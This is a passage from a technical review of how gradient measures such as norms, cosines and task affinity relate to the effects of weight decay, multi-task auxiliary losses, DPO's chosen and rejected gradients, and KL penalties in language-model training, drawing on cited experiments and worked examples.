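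Language models are a harder test, because they aren't exactly scale-invariant. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They recorded the effective learning rate of runs with weight decay, then trained without decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced it. The loss curves matched throughout training with 32-bit numbers, but the runs without decay diverged in the less precise bfloat16 format. Weight decay therefore also had a stabilising effect that the learning-rate schedule couldn't replace.

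Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the match more precisely. After they adapted the learning rate of a run without decay, its loss differed from that of the run with decay by an average of 0.0048, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 when they changed only the random seed in the same model. Across 26 comparisons with prescribed weight norms, covering several architectures, datasets and optimizers, the median difference was 0.0025.

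The match depended on the architecture. Removing one type of normalisation from the attention layers and fixing the adjustable scales of the others raised the average error from 0.0023 to 0.0184, even though fixing the scales brought the network closer to scale invariance. Exact invariance therefore can't explain the close match in language models, and the mechanism is still unknown. Liu and colleagues also limit their claim to the loss, since models with the same loss may differ in their representations or performance on other tasks.

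Golatkar and colleagues argue that the effective learning rate explains only part of weight decay's effect in image classifiers, because weight decay had similar timing effects without batch normalisation. This rules out an explanation that requires exact scale invariance, but it is weaker evidence against a broader role for the effective learning rate, given the results in language models. Their own data suggest that the timing of the effective learning rate matters, because its average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100.

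### Benefits that appear after the term is gone

Weight decay can keep affecting training after it stops, because the weights keep their norm from one step to the next. Arefin and colleagues applied decay for the first 44% of training in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and compared this run with one that had no decay. When the decay ended, the loss was 0.26 nats higher than in the run without decay. It became lower only after 73% of training, and finished 0.0275 nats lower.

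The effect lasted because the weights remained smaller after the decay stopped, which made each later update larger relative to the weights. The weight norms were 12 to 16% of their values in the run without decay when the decay stopped, and 60 to 66% at the end.

To test whether these relative step sizes mattered, Arefin and colleagues held the norms constant in the 162-million-parameter model and replayed the relative step sizes from earlier runs with and without a short period of weight decay. The step sizes from the run with decay improved the final loss by 0.022 to 0.023 nats, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. They then used the step sizes from the run without decay for the first 320 updates, when decay had been active in the other run, and switched to those from the run with decay afterwards. This reproduced 0.0181 of the 0.0221-nat improvement. Most of the benefit in the replay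 therefore came from step sizes recorded after decay had ended, when its own displacement and credit were zero.

The delay itself has a plausible explanation. For a simple linear regression with a constant learning rate, D'Angelo and colleagues use a bound of the form

excess loss ≲ (1 − ημ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖² + ησ²

where w* is the best set of weights, μ is a lower limit on the curvature and σ² limits the noise in the gradients. A larger learning rate shrinks the first part faster but increases the second. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate higher, so the model learns faster but has more noise in its loss. When the learning rate falls near the end, the noise fades and the lower loss becomes visible. Liu and colleagues describe the gain as acquired early and revealed late.

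This would also explain why less decay late in training can help. Liu and colleagues found that a run with a high effective learning rate early and a sharper decline later finished with a lower loss than a run with ordinary weight decay. Apte's rule, which weakens decay as the learning rate falls, has a similar effect on the weight norms. In a model with about 932 million parameters, a run using the rule matched the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement comes from stopping decay and the loss from counteracting each other or from changing the effective learning rate, because the rule does both.

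The effective learning rate explains how weight decay can influence later training, but not which schedule is best. When Arefin and colleagues continued with a weaker decay after the initial window, the relative steps stayed larger but the final improvement shrank from 0.0171 to 0.0071 nats. Early decay also did not help a 405-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, so the benefit depends on the optimizer.

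### What a full time series can reveal

Logging every term's gradient and displacement throughout the run, instead of reporting one total, reveals some of these problems. Opposed terms are the easiest to identify. In the example that settles at 0.5, the total gradient falls to zero, the cosine between the two gradients is −1, and both displacements keep growing steadily after x stops. A researcher could then separately report the movement before and after x settled. But the log contains only the slopes along the run's path from 0 to 0.5. If the first loss had the same slopes up to 0.5 but its minimum were at 0.6 or 100 instead of 1, the log would be identical, but removing the second term would have a very different effect.

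For the brief push, the auxiliary term's total share is only 5%, but a time series shows that its signed share starts at 125%, because the main term pushes the other way, and is still 46% when the push ends. The main term's gradient changes direction at 0.22 units of time. A researcher could infer from this that x would initially have moved left without the auxiliary term, but not how far.

In a real network, even this warning is hard to recognise. Lan and colleagues found that weights can reverse direction every few steps, so a reversal rarely means the outcome is about to change. Logging gradients more often doesn't help, because the missing information is about parameter values the run never visited.

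The cosine between two terms' gradients isn't a reliable test of redundancy. Duplicate terms have a cosine of 1 throughout the run, but terms can also replace each other when their gradients are at right angles. Suppose one term moves x from 0 to 1, another moves y from 0 to 1, and performance is measured by (1 − x)²(1 − y)², which falls to zero if either parameter reaches 1. The two terms have a cosine of 0 and each gets half the credit, yet removing either one leaves the final result unchanged. Conversely, the losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 2)² have a cosine of 1 as long as x is below 1, but training on both settles at x = 1.5, and removing either one changes the end point.

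Even a log of gradients and credits at every step would be misleading for weight decay, because the credits stay near zero. Recording the norm of each weight matrix and the size of each update relative to that norm would show that the effective learning rate is changing, but not what the norms would have been without decay or whether the final model would have been worse. D'Angelo et al. and Liu et al. could answer those questions because they trained comparison runs.

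## Do gradient measures predict what happens when the model is retrained?

To test whether a gradient measure predicts the effect of removing a loss term, researchers need gradients logged during training and results from retraining the same model with different terms. Most studies that have both come from multi-task learning, where each task contributes one loss term and researchers often train the same network on different sets of tasks.

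A gradient measure might predict the retrained model's training loss or its performance on test data. It might also rank the loss terms a researcher could add or drop, without predicting the size of each term's effect. A measure can work for one of these purposes and fail for another.

### Training loss and test accuracy

Gradients are most closely connected to the training loss, since a small gradient-descent step on one term raises the loss of any term with an opposing gradient. Mueller and colleagues found that, over whole training runs, networks trained on several tasks generally finished with a higher training loss on a given task than networks trained on that task alone.

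Test accuracy did not follow the same pattern. One experiment split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into two halves and treated the first as the target task. Adding the second half as another task improved test accuracy on the target, while adding it with shuffled labels reduced accuracy. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. They also appeared between networks with the same training loss on the target, so differences in that loss can't explain them.

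A second experiment tested gradient conflict directly. The CIFAR-100 image dataset divides into 20 tasks with five classes each, such as five kinds of fish. Mueller and colleagues chose three target tasks and added random sets of auxiliary tasks, so that each network trained on 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. They trained each combination with three random seeds. At every epoch, they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the total gradient on the shared encoder, averaged over 200 batches.

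The cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy on the target task. Networks with lower cosines did have greater sharpness (the most the loss can rise after a small change in the parameters), a larger Fisher trace early in training, and more variation between the gradients of individual examples, all of which earlier research on single-task networks had linked to worse generalisation. But for the fish task, the auxiliary set with the lowest cosine produced the highest test accuracy, despite having the worst values for all three properties.

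However, the experiment doesn't fully separate conflict from the number of tasks. A term's cosine with the total tends to fall as terms are added, even if none of them conflict. If the gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine would be 0.71 with 2 tasks and 0.22 with 20. More tasks also give the encoder more images to learn from, which could improve accuracy while the cosine falls. Comparing only sets with the same number of tasks would avoid this problem.

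The test sets also have only 500 images per task, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which could hide a weak correlation. The results are good evidence against using this cosine to predict test accuracy, but they don't show that conflict has no effect on accuracy.

Sharpness did not reliably predict changes in accuracy either. Compared with training on each task alone, training on all 20 together reduced accuracy by 8.8 percentage points for fruits and vegetables and raised it by 3.9 points for large herbivores, but sharpness increased for both. It also increased by 0.04 for large carnivores, which lost 3.4 points of accuracy, and by 0.07 for invertebrates, which gained 3.5.

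The timing of the measurement may matter. According to Mueller and colleagues, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* found that conflict at the beginning of training partly correlated with the effect on test performance, while conflict near the end was unrelated to it. This fits with the clothing experiment, where the accuracy differences appeared early.

More generally, conflict need not be harmful. Du and colleagues point out that to prevent overfitting, a regularizer must at some stage stop the network from following the training loss downhill. The gradient of a regularizer that works can therefore have a negative cosine with the main loss's gradient. An auxiliary gradient with a cosine of 1 only makes the step longer, like a higher learning rate. Du and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of auxiliary losses to their gradients not being perfectly aligned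 with the main one.

### Does reducing conflict help?

Researchers have developed many multi-task optimizers on the assumption that reducing conflict between tasks improves the model. PCGrad changes the direction of the step so that it agrees better with every task's gradient, GradNorm rescales the losses so that all tasks learn at a similar rate, and MGDA searches for a step that improves all tasks at once. The theoretical support for these methods comes largely from convergence proofs in simplified settings and from toy problems where ordinary gradient descent gets stuck.

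Evidence from full-sized networks is less favourable. Mueller and colleagues cite two 2022 papers that found that these optimizers do not consistently outperform gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses: *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* by Kurin and colleagues, and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* by Xin and colleagues.

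Mueller and colleagues found similar results in their own tests of PCGrad, GradNorm and MGDA. On most tasks, test performance did not differ significantly from that of the plain sum. The optimizers also often reached a higher minimum training loss than the plain sum, although lowering it is one of their main purposes. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly changed the accuracy of four tasks, improving some and harming others. For all four, it raised the minimum training loss and reduced sharpness and the Fisher trace, so none of these changes could be used to tell which tasks had improved.

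Kurin and colleagues suggest that such optimizers sometimes help because they have an effect similar to early stopping, which limits overfitting by ending training before the network fits its data too closely. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) report results consistent with this in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. They trained networks to recognise nine attributes of faces in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The test errors for the nine attributes totalled 50.00 percentage points with the plain sum of losses, 49.99 with PCGrad and 50.11 with GradNorm. When they trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, all three methods did worse, but PCGrad and GradNorm significantly outperformed the plain sum.

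Early stopping doesn't explain every result, though. Mueller and colleagues also found that the optimizers stopped learning several tasks early, but this had little correlation with which tasks improved.

### Switching off an auxiliary loss when it conflicts

When only one task matters, a training program can use the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients to decide at each step whether to include an auxiliary loss. In the simplest version of Du and colleagues' method, the program adds the auxiliary gradient if the cosine is zero or positive, and otherwise uses the main gradient alone. Another version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine whenever the cosine is positive.

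The earlier example with main loss (θ − 10)² and auxiliary loss θ² shows how this can help. Starting again from −20 with a step size of 0.1, the gate keeps the auxiliary term until θ becomes positive and then switches it off. After ten steps, the results are:

| Training rule | Final θ | Final main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms throughout | 4.8 | 26.5 |
| Main term only | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Auxiliary term only while the gradients agree | 7.8 | 4.7 |

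Removing the auxiliary term from the start works better than keeping it throughout, but keeping it for only the first four steps works best. The cosine can be used to tell when to remove the term because there is only one parameter and a single minimum to reach.

Du and colleagues prove that the gated method converges on the main loss if the steps are small enough, because the combined step never points in a direction that increases that loss. The proof does not cover how fast it converges. In one of their toy examples, the gate slowed training because the auxiliary gradient moved the parameters into a flat region, even though the main loss kept falling.

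To test the cosine on real images, they trained networks to recognise one ImageNet class, with a second class as the auxiliary task. Three pairs of classes were similar, such as trimarans and catamarans, and three were dissimilar, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. The cosines were higher for the similar pairs and mostly negative for the dissimilar pairs. Training on both tasks lowered main-task accuracy for dissimilar pairs. For similar pairs, it made little difference to final accuracy, although the gated method learned faster at first than training on the main task alone.

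In this experiment, the cosine correctly identified the harmful auxiliary tasks, but the task pairs were all either very similar or very dissimilar. The cosine would be more useful if it could also distinguish between tasks of intermediate similarity. The gate was also slow, blocking the harmful tasks only from about step 15,000, after which accuracy recovered to the single-task level.

A test on handwritten digits gave more mixed results. The main task was to classify ordinary MNIST digits, and the auxiliary task was to classify the same digits rotated by a fixed angle. The table gives the average test error on the main task over ten runs.

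| Rotation in auxiliary task | Main task only | Both tasks | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14% | 2.19% | 2.11% |
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

The gate removed all of the harm at 45° but only a third at 135°. At 135°, the auxiliary task was still harmful on balance even though the program used it only at steps with a non-negative measured cosine. Noise in the cosine may explain some of this, since standard deviations between runs were 0.08 to 0.22 percentage points. Another possible reason is that a step can lower the main loss and still lead towards parameters that are worse later.

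Noise can also make the gate switch off a useful term. Du and colleagues trained agents to collect rewards in 1,000 small grid worlds, with an auxiliary loss for copying a teacher. When the teacher's advice only partly suited the new world, gated agents earned about 3 points on average, compared with about 1 for agents trained on the reward alone or on the plain sum of the two losses. When the teacher was perfect, the plain sum outperformed the gate. The cosine came from a single noisy sample of the policy gradient, so the gate sometimes switched off a loss that was always helpful.

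Du and colleagues warn that the cosine is "a local quantity" and cannot support conclusions about the whole run. A negative cosine at one step doesn't mean that keeping the auxiliary loss would slow training overall, because a step that raises the main loss can move the network out of a poor minimum. They suspect such cases are rare in networks with very many parameters, but leave the question open.

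### Choosing which tasks to train together

A cosine measures only the angle between two gradients. Fifty and colleagues instead measure how much a step on one task would change another task's loss. Their inter-task affinity, also called lookahead affinity, of task i onto task j is

Z_{i→j} = 1 − L_j(θ − η∇L_i) / L_j(θ)

where θ stands for the shared parameters only. To compute it, the program takes a trial step on task i and evaluates task j's loss on the same batch, keeping task j's own output layers fixed. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity is 0.01. A negative value means that the step on task i would make task j worse. The program averages these values over the run.

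For small steps and loss weights of 1, the affinity is approximately η g_i·g_j / L_j. This uses the same dot product as the table of per-term gradients but expresses the result as a fraction of task j's loss. Unlike the cosine, the affinity scales with the lengths of the gradients. It also depends on the curvature of task j's loss, because the program evaluates that loss after the step.

Fifty and colleagues used task affinity to divide tasks among several networks. They trained one network on all the tasks, recorded the affinities between every pair, and searched for the groups with the highest total affinity. For groups of three or more, they averaged the pairwise affinities onto each task. They compared the resulting groups with groups based on gradient cosines and groups chosen by HOA, which retrains a network for each pair of tasks and uses the results to predict how larger groups would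 perform.

For the nine CelebA attributes, they also trained a network on each of the 511 possible sets of tasks to find the best grouping by exhaustive retraining. The table shows test errors summed over the nine attributes and averaged over three runs. A single network trained on all nine attributes has a total error of 50.00.

| Method | 2 networks | 3 networks | 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
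| Gradient cosine | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 |
| Retrained pairs (HOA) | 49.73 | 49.73 | 49.73 |
| Lookahead affinity | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| Best by exhaustive retraining | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 |

Groupings chosen by lookahead affinity achieved 54% of the best possible improvement with two networks, 44% with three and 36% with four. They had the lowest total error of the three prediction methods in each case, but often by a small margin. With two networks, the lead over HOA was 0.07 points, while the standard error for a single attribute was as high as 0.20. The gap between these groupings and the best one is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Fifty and colleagues chose the best grouping by its test error, which favours networks that did well by chance.

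HOA's results also show that the difficulty isn't limited to gradient measures. HOA uses retraining results for every pair of tasks, but it still missed the best groupings because a larger group's effect is not simply the average of its pairs' effects.

The second dataset, Taskonomy, contains indoor scenes with five tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges. Cosines and affinities selected the same groups. With two networks, those groups had a total test loss of 0.529, compared with 0.540 for HOA and 0.518 for the best grouping. With three networks, HOA did much better, at 0.492 compared with 0.525 for the gradient methods and 0.486 for the best grouping. Each of these figures comes from a single run. One shared network had a loss of 0.594 and five separate networks had 0.535, so much of the improvement over the shared network came just from separating the tasks.

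Fifty and colleagues also tested how well affinity ranks partners for a single task. For each of the nine CelebA attributes, they compared the partner with the highest affinity with the best, worst and average partners found by retraining. The highest-affinity partner improved test accuracy by an average of 1.8% over a random one, compared with 2.9% for the best partner. It beat a random partner for seven attributes, matched one for another attribute, and was the worst available partner for the remaining attribute.

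The reported correlation of 0.93 between the results of the chosen and best partners is less impressive than it sounds. It compares two sets of accuracies across the nine attributes, not predicted and actual effects. It also depends heavily on one attribute with an unusually large improvement of 8.4%, and falls to 0.63 without that attribute.

For the attribute with the worst choice of partner, the normalised affinities of the best and worst candidates differed by only 0.04, compared with at least 0.16 for every other attribute. The affinities were therefore a weak basis for preferring any partner. A researcher could treat a similarly narrow spread as a reason to retrain instead of relying on the ranking.

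Affinities require far less compute than retraining. On CelebA, finding groups from affinities was 22 times faster than HOA. On Taskonomy, it was 11.6 times faster and saved 2,008 GPU-hours, which implies that the affinity run took about 190 hours. An ordinary run on all five tasks took 146 hours. Computing cosines took 140 GPU-hours more than computing affinities. These totals exclude training the final networks, which every method requires.

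Measuring affinities every 10 steps produced groupings as good as measuring them at every step. Measuring every 100 steps cut the advantage over random groupings from 5.1% to 2.1%. Sparse logging may therefore be adequate for describing a run but too noisy for ranking loss terms. Measuring only in the first, middle or last quarter of training also reduced the advantage, to 3.7%, 4.3% and 4.0% respectively.

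Affinities computed on training data and on validation data had a correlation of 0.98 and led to groupings with nearly identical errors. A step on task i doesn't fit task j's training labels directly, so its effect on task j's loss should be similar on both kinds of data. This reasoning doesn't apply to a task's effect on itself, so affinities computed on training data cannot be used to tell whether a task would do best alone, although that was never the best option in these experiments.

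To help predict the effect of removing tasks, an affinity measured while training on many tasks must also hold when some of them are gone. Fifty and colleagues tested this by training two five-task networks that had only two tasks in common. The affinities between those two tasks were similar in both networks. They caution that this may not hold if another task severely disrupts training.

The best grouping can change with the training settings. Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate and repeated the exhaustive search. The new winners did 1.2 to 3.2% worse under the original settings than the original winners. With half the batch size, the difference was 0.3 to 1.9%. A ranking from exhaustive retraining can therefore become outdated too, while an affinity measured under the current settings at least reflects them.

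Affinity can also mislead in a simple case with no noise. Fifty and colleagues consider a main task with the loss ½(x_1² + 10x_2²), starting at (−2, −1), where the loss is 7. They compare two auxiliary tasks, b and c, whose gradients have the same length as the main gradient:

| Step | Main loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Task b alone | 6.96 |
| Task c alone | 6.98 |
| Main task and b | 6.09 |
| Main task and c | 6.07 |

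Task b has the higher affinity, but task c is the better one to train alongside the main task. Task b helps by moving x_2 towards zero, which the main task's gradient already does strongly, so part of b's contribution is redundant. Task c mainly improves x_1, which the main task's gradient hardly moves. The affinity doesn't reflect this difference because it measures the effect of each auxiliary step without the main task's step.

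Two differences between the studies may explain why these results are more favorable than those of Mueller and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between gradients and test accuracy. First, Fifty and colleagues tested whether a measure can choose a better-than-random partner, which it can do even if it predicts accuracy poorly. Second, every CelebA photograph has labels for all nine attributes, while each CIFAR-100 image belongs to only one task. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* found that cosines matched the relationships between molecular tasks only when the tasks shared enough molecules, so shared images may have made the CelebA tasks easier to rank.

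### Gradient norms

Gradient size alone is a poor guide to the effect of removing a term. Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, used a language model with 157.5 million parameters. In each of its last four layers, a controller gives half of the tokens the full computation and sends the rest through a path that uses less. Lin trained only the controller and this second path.

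The objective combines the usual language-modelling loss with terms that control how often the model uses the full computation. Lin also tested two kinds of auxiliary loss. A prediction loss trains a component of the controller to forecast the results of both the full computation and the one that takes less compute. Two usefulness losses train the controller's scores to match an estimate of how much each token would benefit from the full computation. The table gives averages over three seeds.

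| Controller | Auxiliary losses | Average gradient norm | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With predictor | Prediction and usefulness | 8.06 | 5.0614 |
| With predictor | Usefulness only | 2.27 | 5.0735 |
| With predictor | Prediction only | 0.51 | 5.0597 |
| Without predictor | Usefulness only | 83.33 | 5.0636 |
| Without predictor | Neither | 0.48 | 5.0589 |

With the predictor, removing either the prediction loss or the usefulness losses lowered the gradient norm, but removing the prediction loss made the model worse, while removing the usefulness losses made it slightly better. Without the prediction loss, the predictor collapsed and gave almost the same output for the full and reduced computations. The controller's scores became nearly constant, so they no longer showed which tokens needed more computation. The gradient norm of 2.27, the lowest of the three runs that used the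 usefulness losses, was a sign of this failure rather than of successful training.

The collapse was visible in the distance between the predictor's two outputs, which was 0.004 to 0.008 in the collapsed runs, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 in runs where Lin kept the prediction loss but shuffled its targets. The cosine between the outputs was close to 1 in both collapsed and healthy runs, so it didn't distinguish them.

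These norms are for the total gradient, so they don't directly measure each term's share. But the drop from 8.06 to 0.51 after removing the usefulness losses suggests those losses supplied most of the gradient. If so, they would have ranked as the largest contributors in a log of norm shares, even though the model did better without them. The improvement was only about 0.002, but it occurred with all three seeds.

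The effect of one term also depended on the others. The controller with a predictor did better than the one without a predictor when the usefulness losses were included, but it had no advantage when Lin removed them.

Lin's main explanation is that the usefulness estimates are biased. They are calculated as if every later layer used the full computation for all tokens, but half of the tokens take a path with less computation. The usefulness losses may also have had too much weight, or their gradients may have conflicted with the language-modelling gradient. Clipping could have contributed, because the training program applied the usefulness losses only at every fifth step and clipped the gradient to a norm of 1. If the gradients at those steps were large, clipping would have shrunk the language-modelling gradient too. Logging each term's gradient separately would show whether the gradients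 conflicted and how much clipping shrank them, but testing whether a smaller weight would help requires another training run.

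## What have these measures shown in preference learning and reinforcement learning of language models?

Researchers have used gradient sizes to explain two common failures in language-model training. In DPO, chosen responses can become less likely. They attribute this to the gradient that pushes down rejected responses being too large. In reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning can stop depending on the question. They attribute this to the KL penalty and similar terms outweighing the reward. If these explanations are right, weakening the dominant gradient should help, which researchers can test by retraining.

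### The two halves of the DPO gradient

Let a be the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x), the log-probability of the chosen response, and b the gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x), the log-probability of the rejected one. For one preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β d (a − b)

d = σ( β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] )

The weight d is the sigmoid from Cho and colleagues' comparison, which starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns.

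The two halves of the DPO gradient, −βd a and βd b, depend on each other. A researcher could log them separately, but they don't come from two loss terms, because the DPO loss isn't a sum of a chosen term and a rejected term.

The gradient terms for the chosen and rejected responses share the weight d, which depends on both responses. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed since the start of training, and the rejected response's has fallen by 50. Then d is σ(−5), or about 0.007. If the loss left out the rejected response, d would be 0.5 at the same parameters, and the chosen response's gradient term would be about 75 times as large. For a single pair, norm shares, cosines and signed shares can't detect this effect, because d cancels out of all three.

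The halves also interact through the dot product a·b. A small gradient-descent step of size η changes the log-probabilities by about

chosen: ηβd (‖a‖² − a·b)

rejected: ηβd (a·b − ‖b‖²)

The gap between them grows by ηβd ‖a − b‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever a·b is larger than ‖a‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 1):

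| Response | Norm share | Signed share | Change in log-probability, in units of ηβd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.31 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Rejected | 0.69 | 1.5 | −3 |

Here, each half's signed share is the fraction of the gap's growth that comes from that response's own change in log-probability. The chosen half's share is negative because the chosen response is becoming less likely, and the gap grows only because the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. In a batch, the gradients of other pairs also change these log-probabilities.

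Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response adds a multiple c of a to the step. The chosen response then becomes more likely if

c > βd (a·b / ‖a‖² − 1)

In the example, c has to exceed βd. With the multipliers calculated earlier for β = 0.1 and a 200-token response, a likelihood term summed over the response far exceeds βd from the start. A length-normalised term is too small until d falls below 0.05, so it might not keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling until later in training.

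### Is the rejected half too large?

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame DPO's weaknesses on an imbalance between the two responses. They measure it by how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability:

(∂L/∂π_θ(y_w|x)) / (∂L/∂π_θ(y_l|x)) = −π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)

If the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, a small change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss ten times as much as an equal change in the chosen response's probability.

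This ratio is not a ratio of parameter gradients, where its factors cancel because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Suppose a model chooses among many responses by giving each a score and converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.0001, the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the scores are almost equally long, despite the tenfold imbalance in the formula. In their theoretical analysis, Ma and colleagues assume that the gradients of all the scores are about equally long and nearly at right angles to each other. Under these assumptions, DPO changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts.

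The rejected half can be written as ∇π_θ(y_l|x) divided by π_θ(y_l|x). As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, and in the softmax example the quotient's length never exceeds √2. The weight d also shrinks towards zero, so the whole gradient from that pair fades. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoPO* that the rejected half becomes extremely large, but this overlooks the shrinking numerator.

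The rejected half of the gradient can still be longer than the chosen half. If a model has only two possible responses and gives the chosen one a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability is nine times as long as that of the chosen response. Whether this happens in a language model has to be measured, and the main evidence in both papers comes from changing the objective rather than from logging gradient norms.

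Ma and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They multiplied the chosen half of the gradient by a factor λ without changing the loss value. The factor depends on the log of π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x), within fixed limits. An asymmetric version can only strengthen the chosen half, while a symmetric version also weakens it when the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, which brings the gradient closer to balance by their definition. They also tried Balanced-DPO, which multiplies the two log-ratios in the loss by weights that sum to 1.

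These objectives were tested on an artificial problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and on a Llama model with seven billion parameters trained on safety preferences. Separate models scored the Llama model's responses for helpfulness and harm.

| Objective | Reward, artificial problem | Helpfulness, Llama | Harm, Llama (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | −0.69 | −1.94 |
| Asymmetric | 4.56 | −0.21 | −2.55 |
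| Symmetric | 5.40 | −0.81 | −1.82 |
| Balanced-DPO | 4.45 | 0.78 | −4.13 |

The symmetric version performed best on the artificial problem but slightly worse than DPO on Llama, where its validation loss sometimes jumped during training. The Llama results therefore support giving the chosen half more weight, but they do not show that balance itself helps.

Balanced-DPO did much better, but it changes more than the balance. When the two responses have similar log-probabilities, both of its weights are close to one half, which has the same effect as halving β in ordinary DPO. Comparing it with a DPO run at half the β would show how much of the improvement comes from this. The table also has only one figure for each objective, with no measure of variation between runs.

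Xiao and colleagues replaced the whole objective. Their loss is

L_InfoPO = −log π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)

and its gradient is −a + [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] b. Both multipliers have size 1 at the start. As the rejected response becomes less likely, its multiplier shrinks, while the chosen response's stays at 1. The two responses no longer share a weight, and the first part of the loss is an ordinary likelihood term. Chosen responses lost less likelihood than under DPO, but this experiment can't show which of the changes was responsible.

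The same comparison includes CPO, a preference loss with an added likelihood term. The table gives scores on the GSM8K mathematics test and win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, both in percent.

| Method | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | GSM8K, Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8 | 12.5 | 38.7 | 15.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 8.9 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| InfoPO | 32.1 | 21.6 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

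CPO did better than DPO at mathematics and worse at chat. This compares two complete methods, so it is weaker evidence about the likelihood term than the ablation by Pang and colleagues, which also found a large gain on GSM8K. InfoPO contains a likelihood term too but had the highest chat scores of the three methods, so the term alone can't explain CPO's poor chat results.

### The gradient of a KL penalty

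In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. The KL penalty is the policy's average log-ratio to the reference model, and its gradient is

∇KL = E[ log (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

where the average is over the policy's own responses. When the policy and the reference are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so the gradient is zero too. It grows as the policy starts to drift.

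Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with a reward of 1, and response B, with a reward of 0. The reference gives each a probability of one half. Let θ be the difference between the policy's two scores, so that A has probability p = σ(θ). The reward's gradient is p(1 − p), and a KL penalty with weight λ contributes −λθ p(1 − p). The penalty's norm share is therefore

λθ / (1 + λθ)

The penalty's norm share is zero at the start and 50% at θ = 1/λ, where the two gradients cancel and training settles. The policy ends up choosing A 73% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.25. The penalty's final norm share is 50% in both runs, as it is whenever two gradients cancel, so it can't show how much the penalty holds the policy back.

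Training programs estimate the penalty from sampled responses, and the choice of estimate affects the gradient norm they log. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of each response. If the program differentiates this while treating the responses as fixed data, the gradient is ∇log π_θ(y|x), whose average over the policy's responses is zero however far the policy has drifted. The logged norm would be positive, but only because of sampling noise. A common alternative is r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x). Its gradient is (1 − r)∇log π_θ(y|x), which is zero for every response at the start of training and pulls the policy towards the reference after that.

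Many programs subtract the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. They treat the log-ratio as a number that lowers a response's reward, and compute one gradient from the combined reward. The penalty has no separate backward pass, so a standard log of loss terms would not list it.

The program can still separate the task reward from the penalty. A policy gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ(y|x) by the response's advantage, which is how much better its reward was than expected. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the program samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It can calculate one set of advantages from the task reward and another from the penalty, divide both by the standard deviation of the combined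 reward, and run a backward pass for each. As with Adam's scaling, this treats the standard deviation as fixed, although both parts affect it.

That shared division can make a small penalty very influential. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.5 for task rewards and 0.01 for penalties, the penalty's part of the advantages has a typical size of about 0.02. But if every response earns the same task reward, only the penalties differ, and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages with a typical size of 1, even if the penalty weight is made ten times smaller.

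### Removing the KL penalty when rewards are rare

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty in the loss. Small two-layer transformers learned to reverse sequences drawn from a two-symbol vocabulary, and earned a reward only if the entire output was correct. The table shows the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training.

| Sequence length | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
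|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
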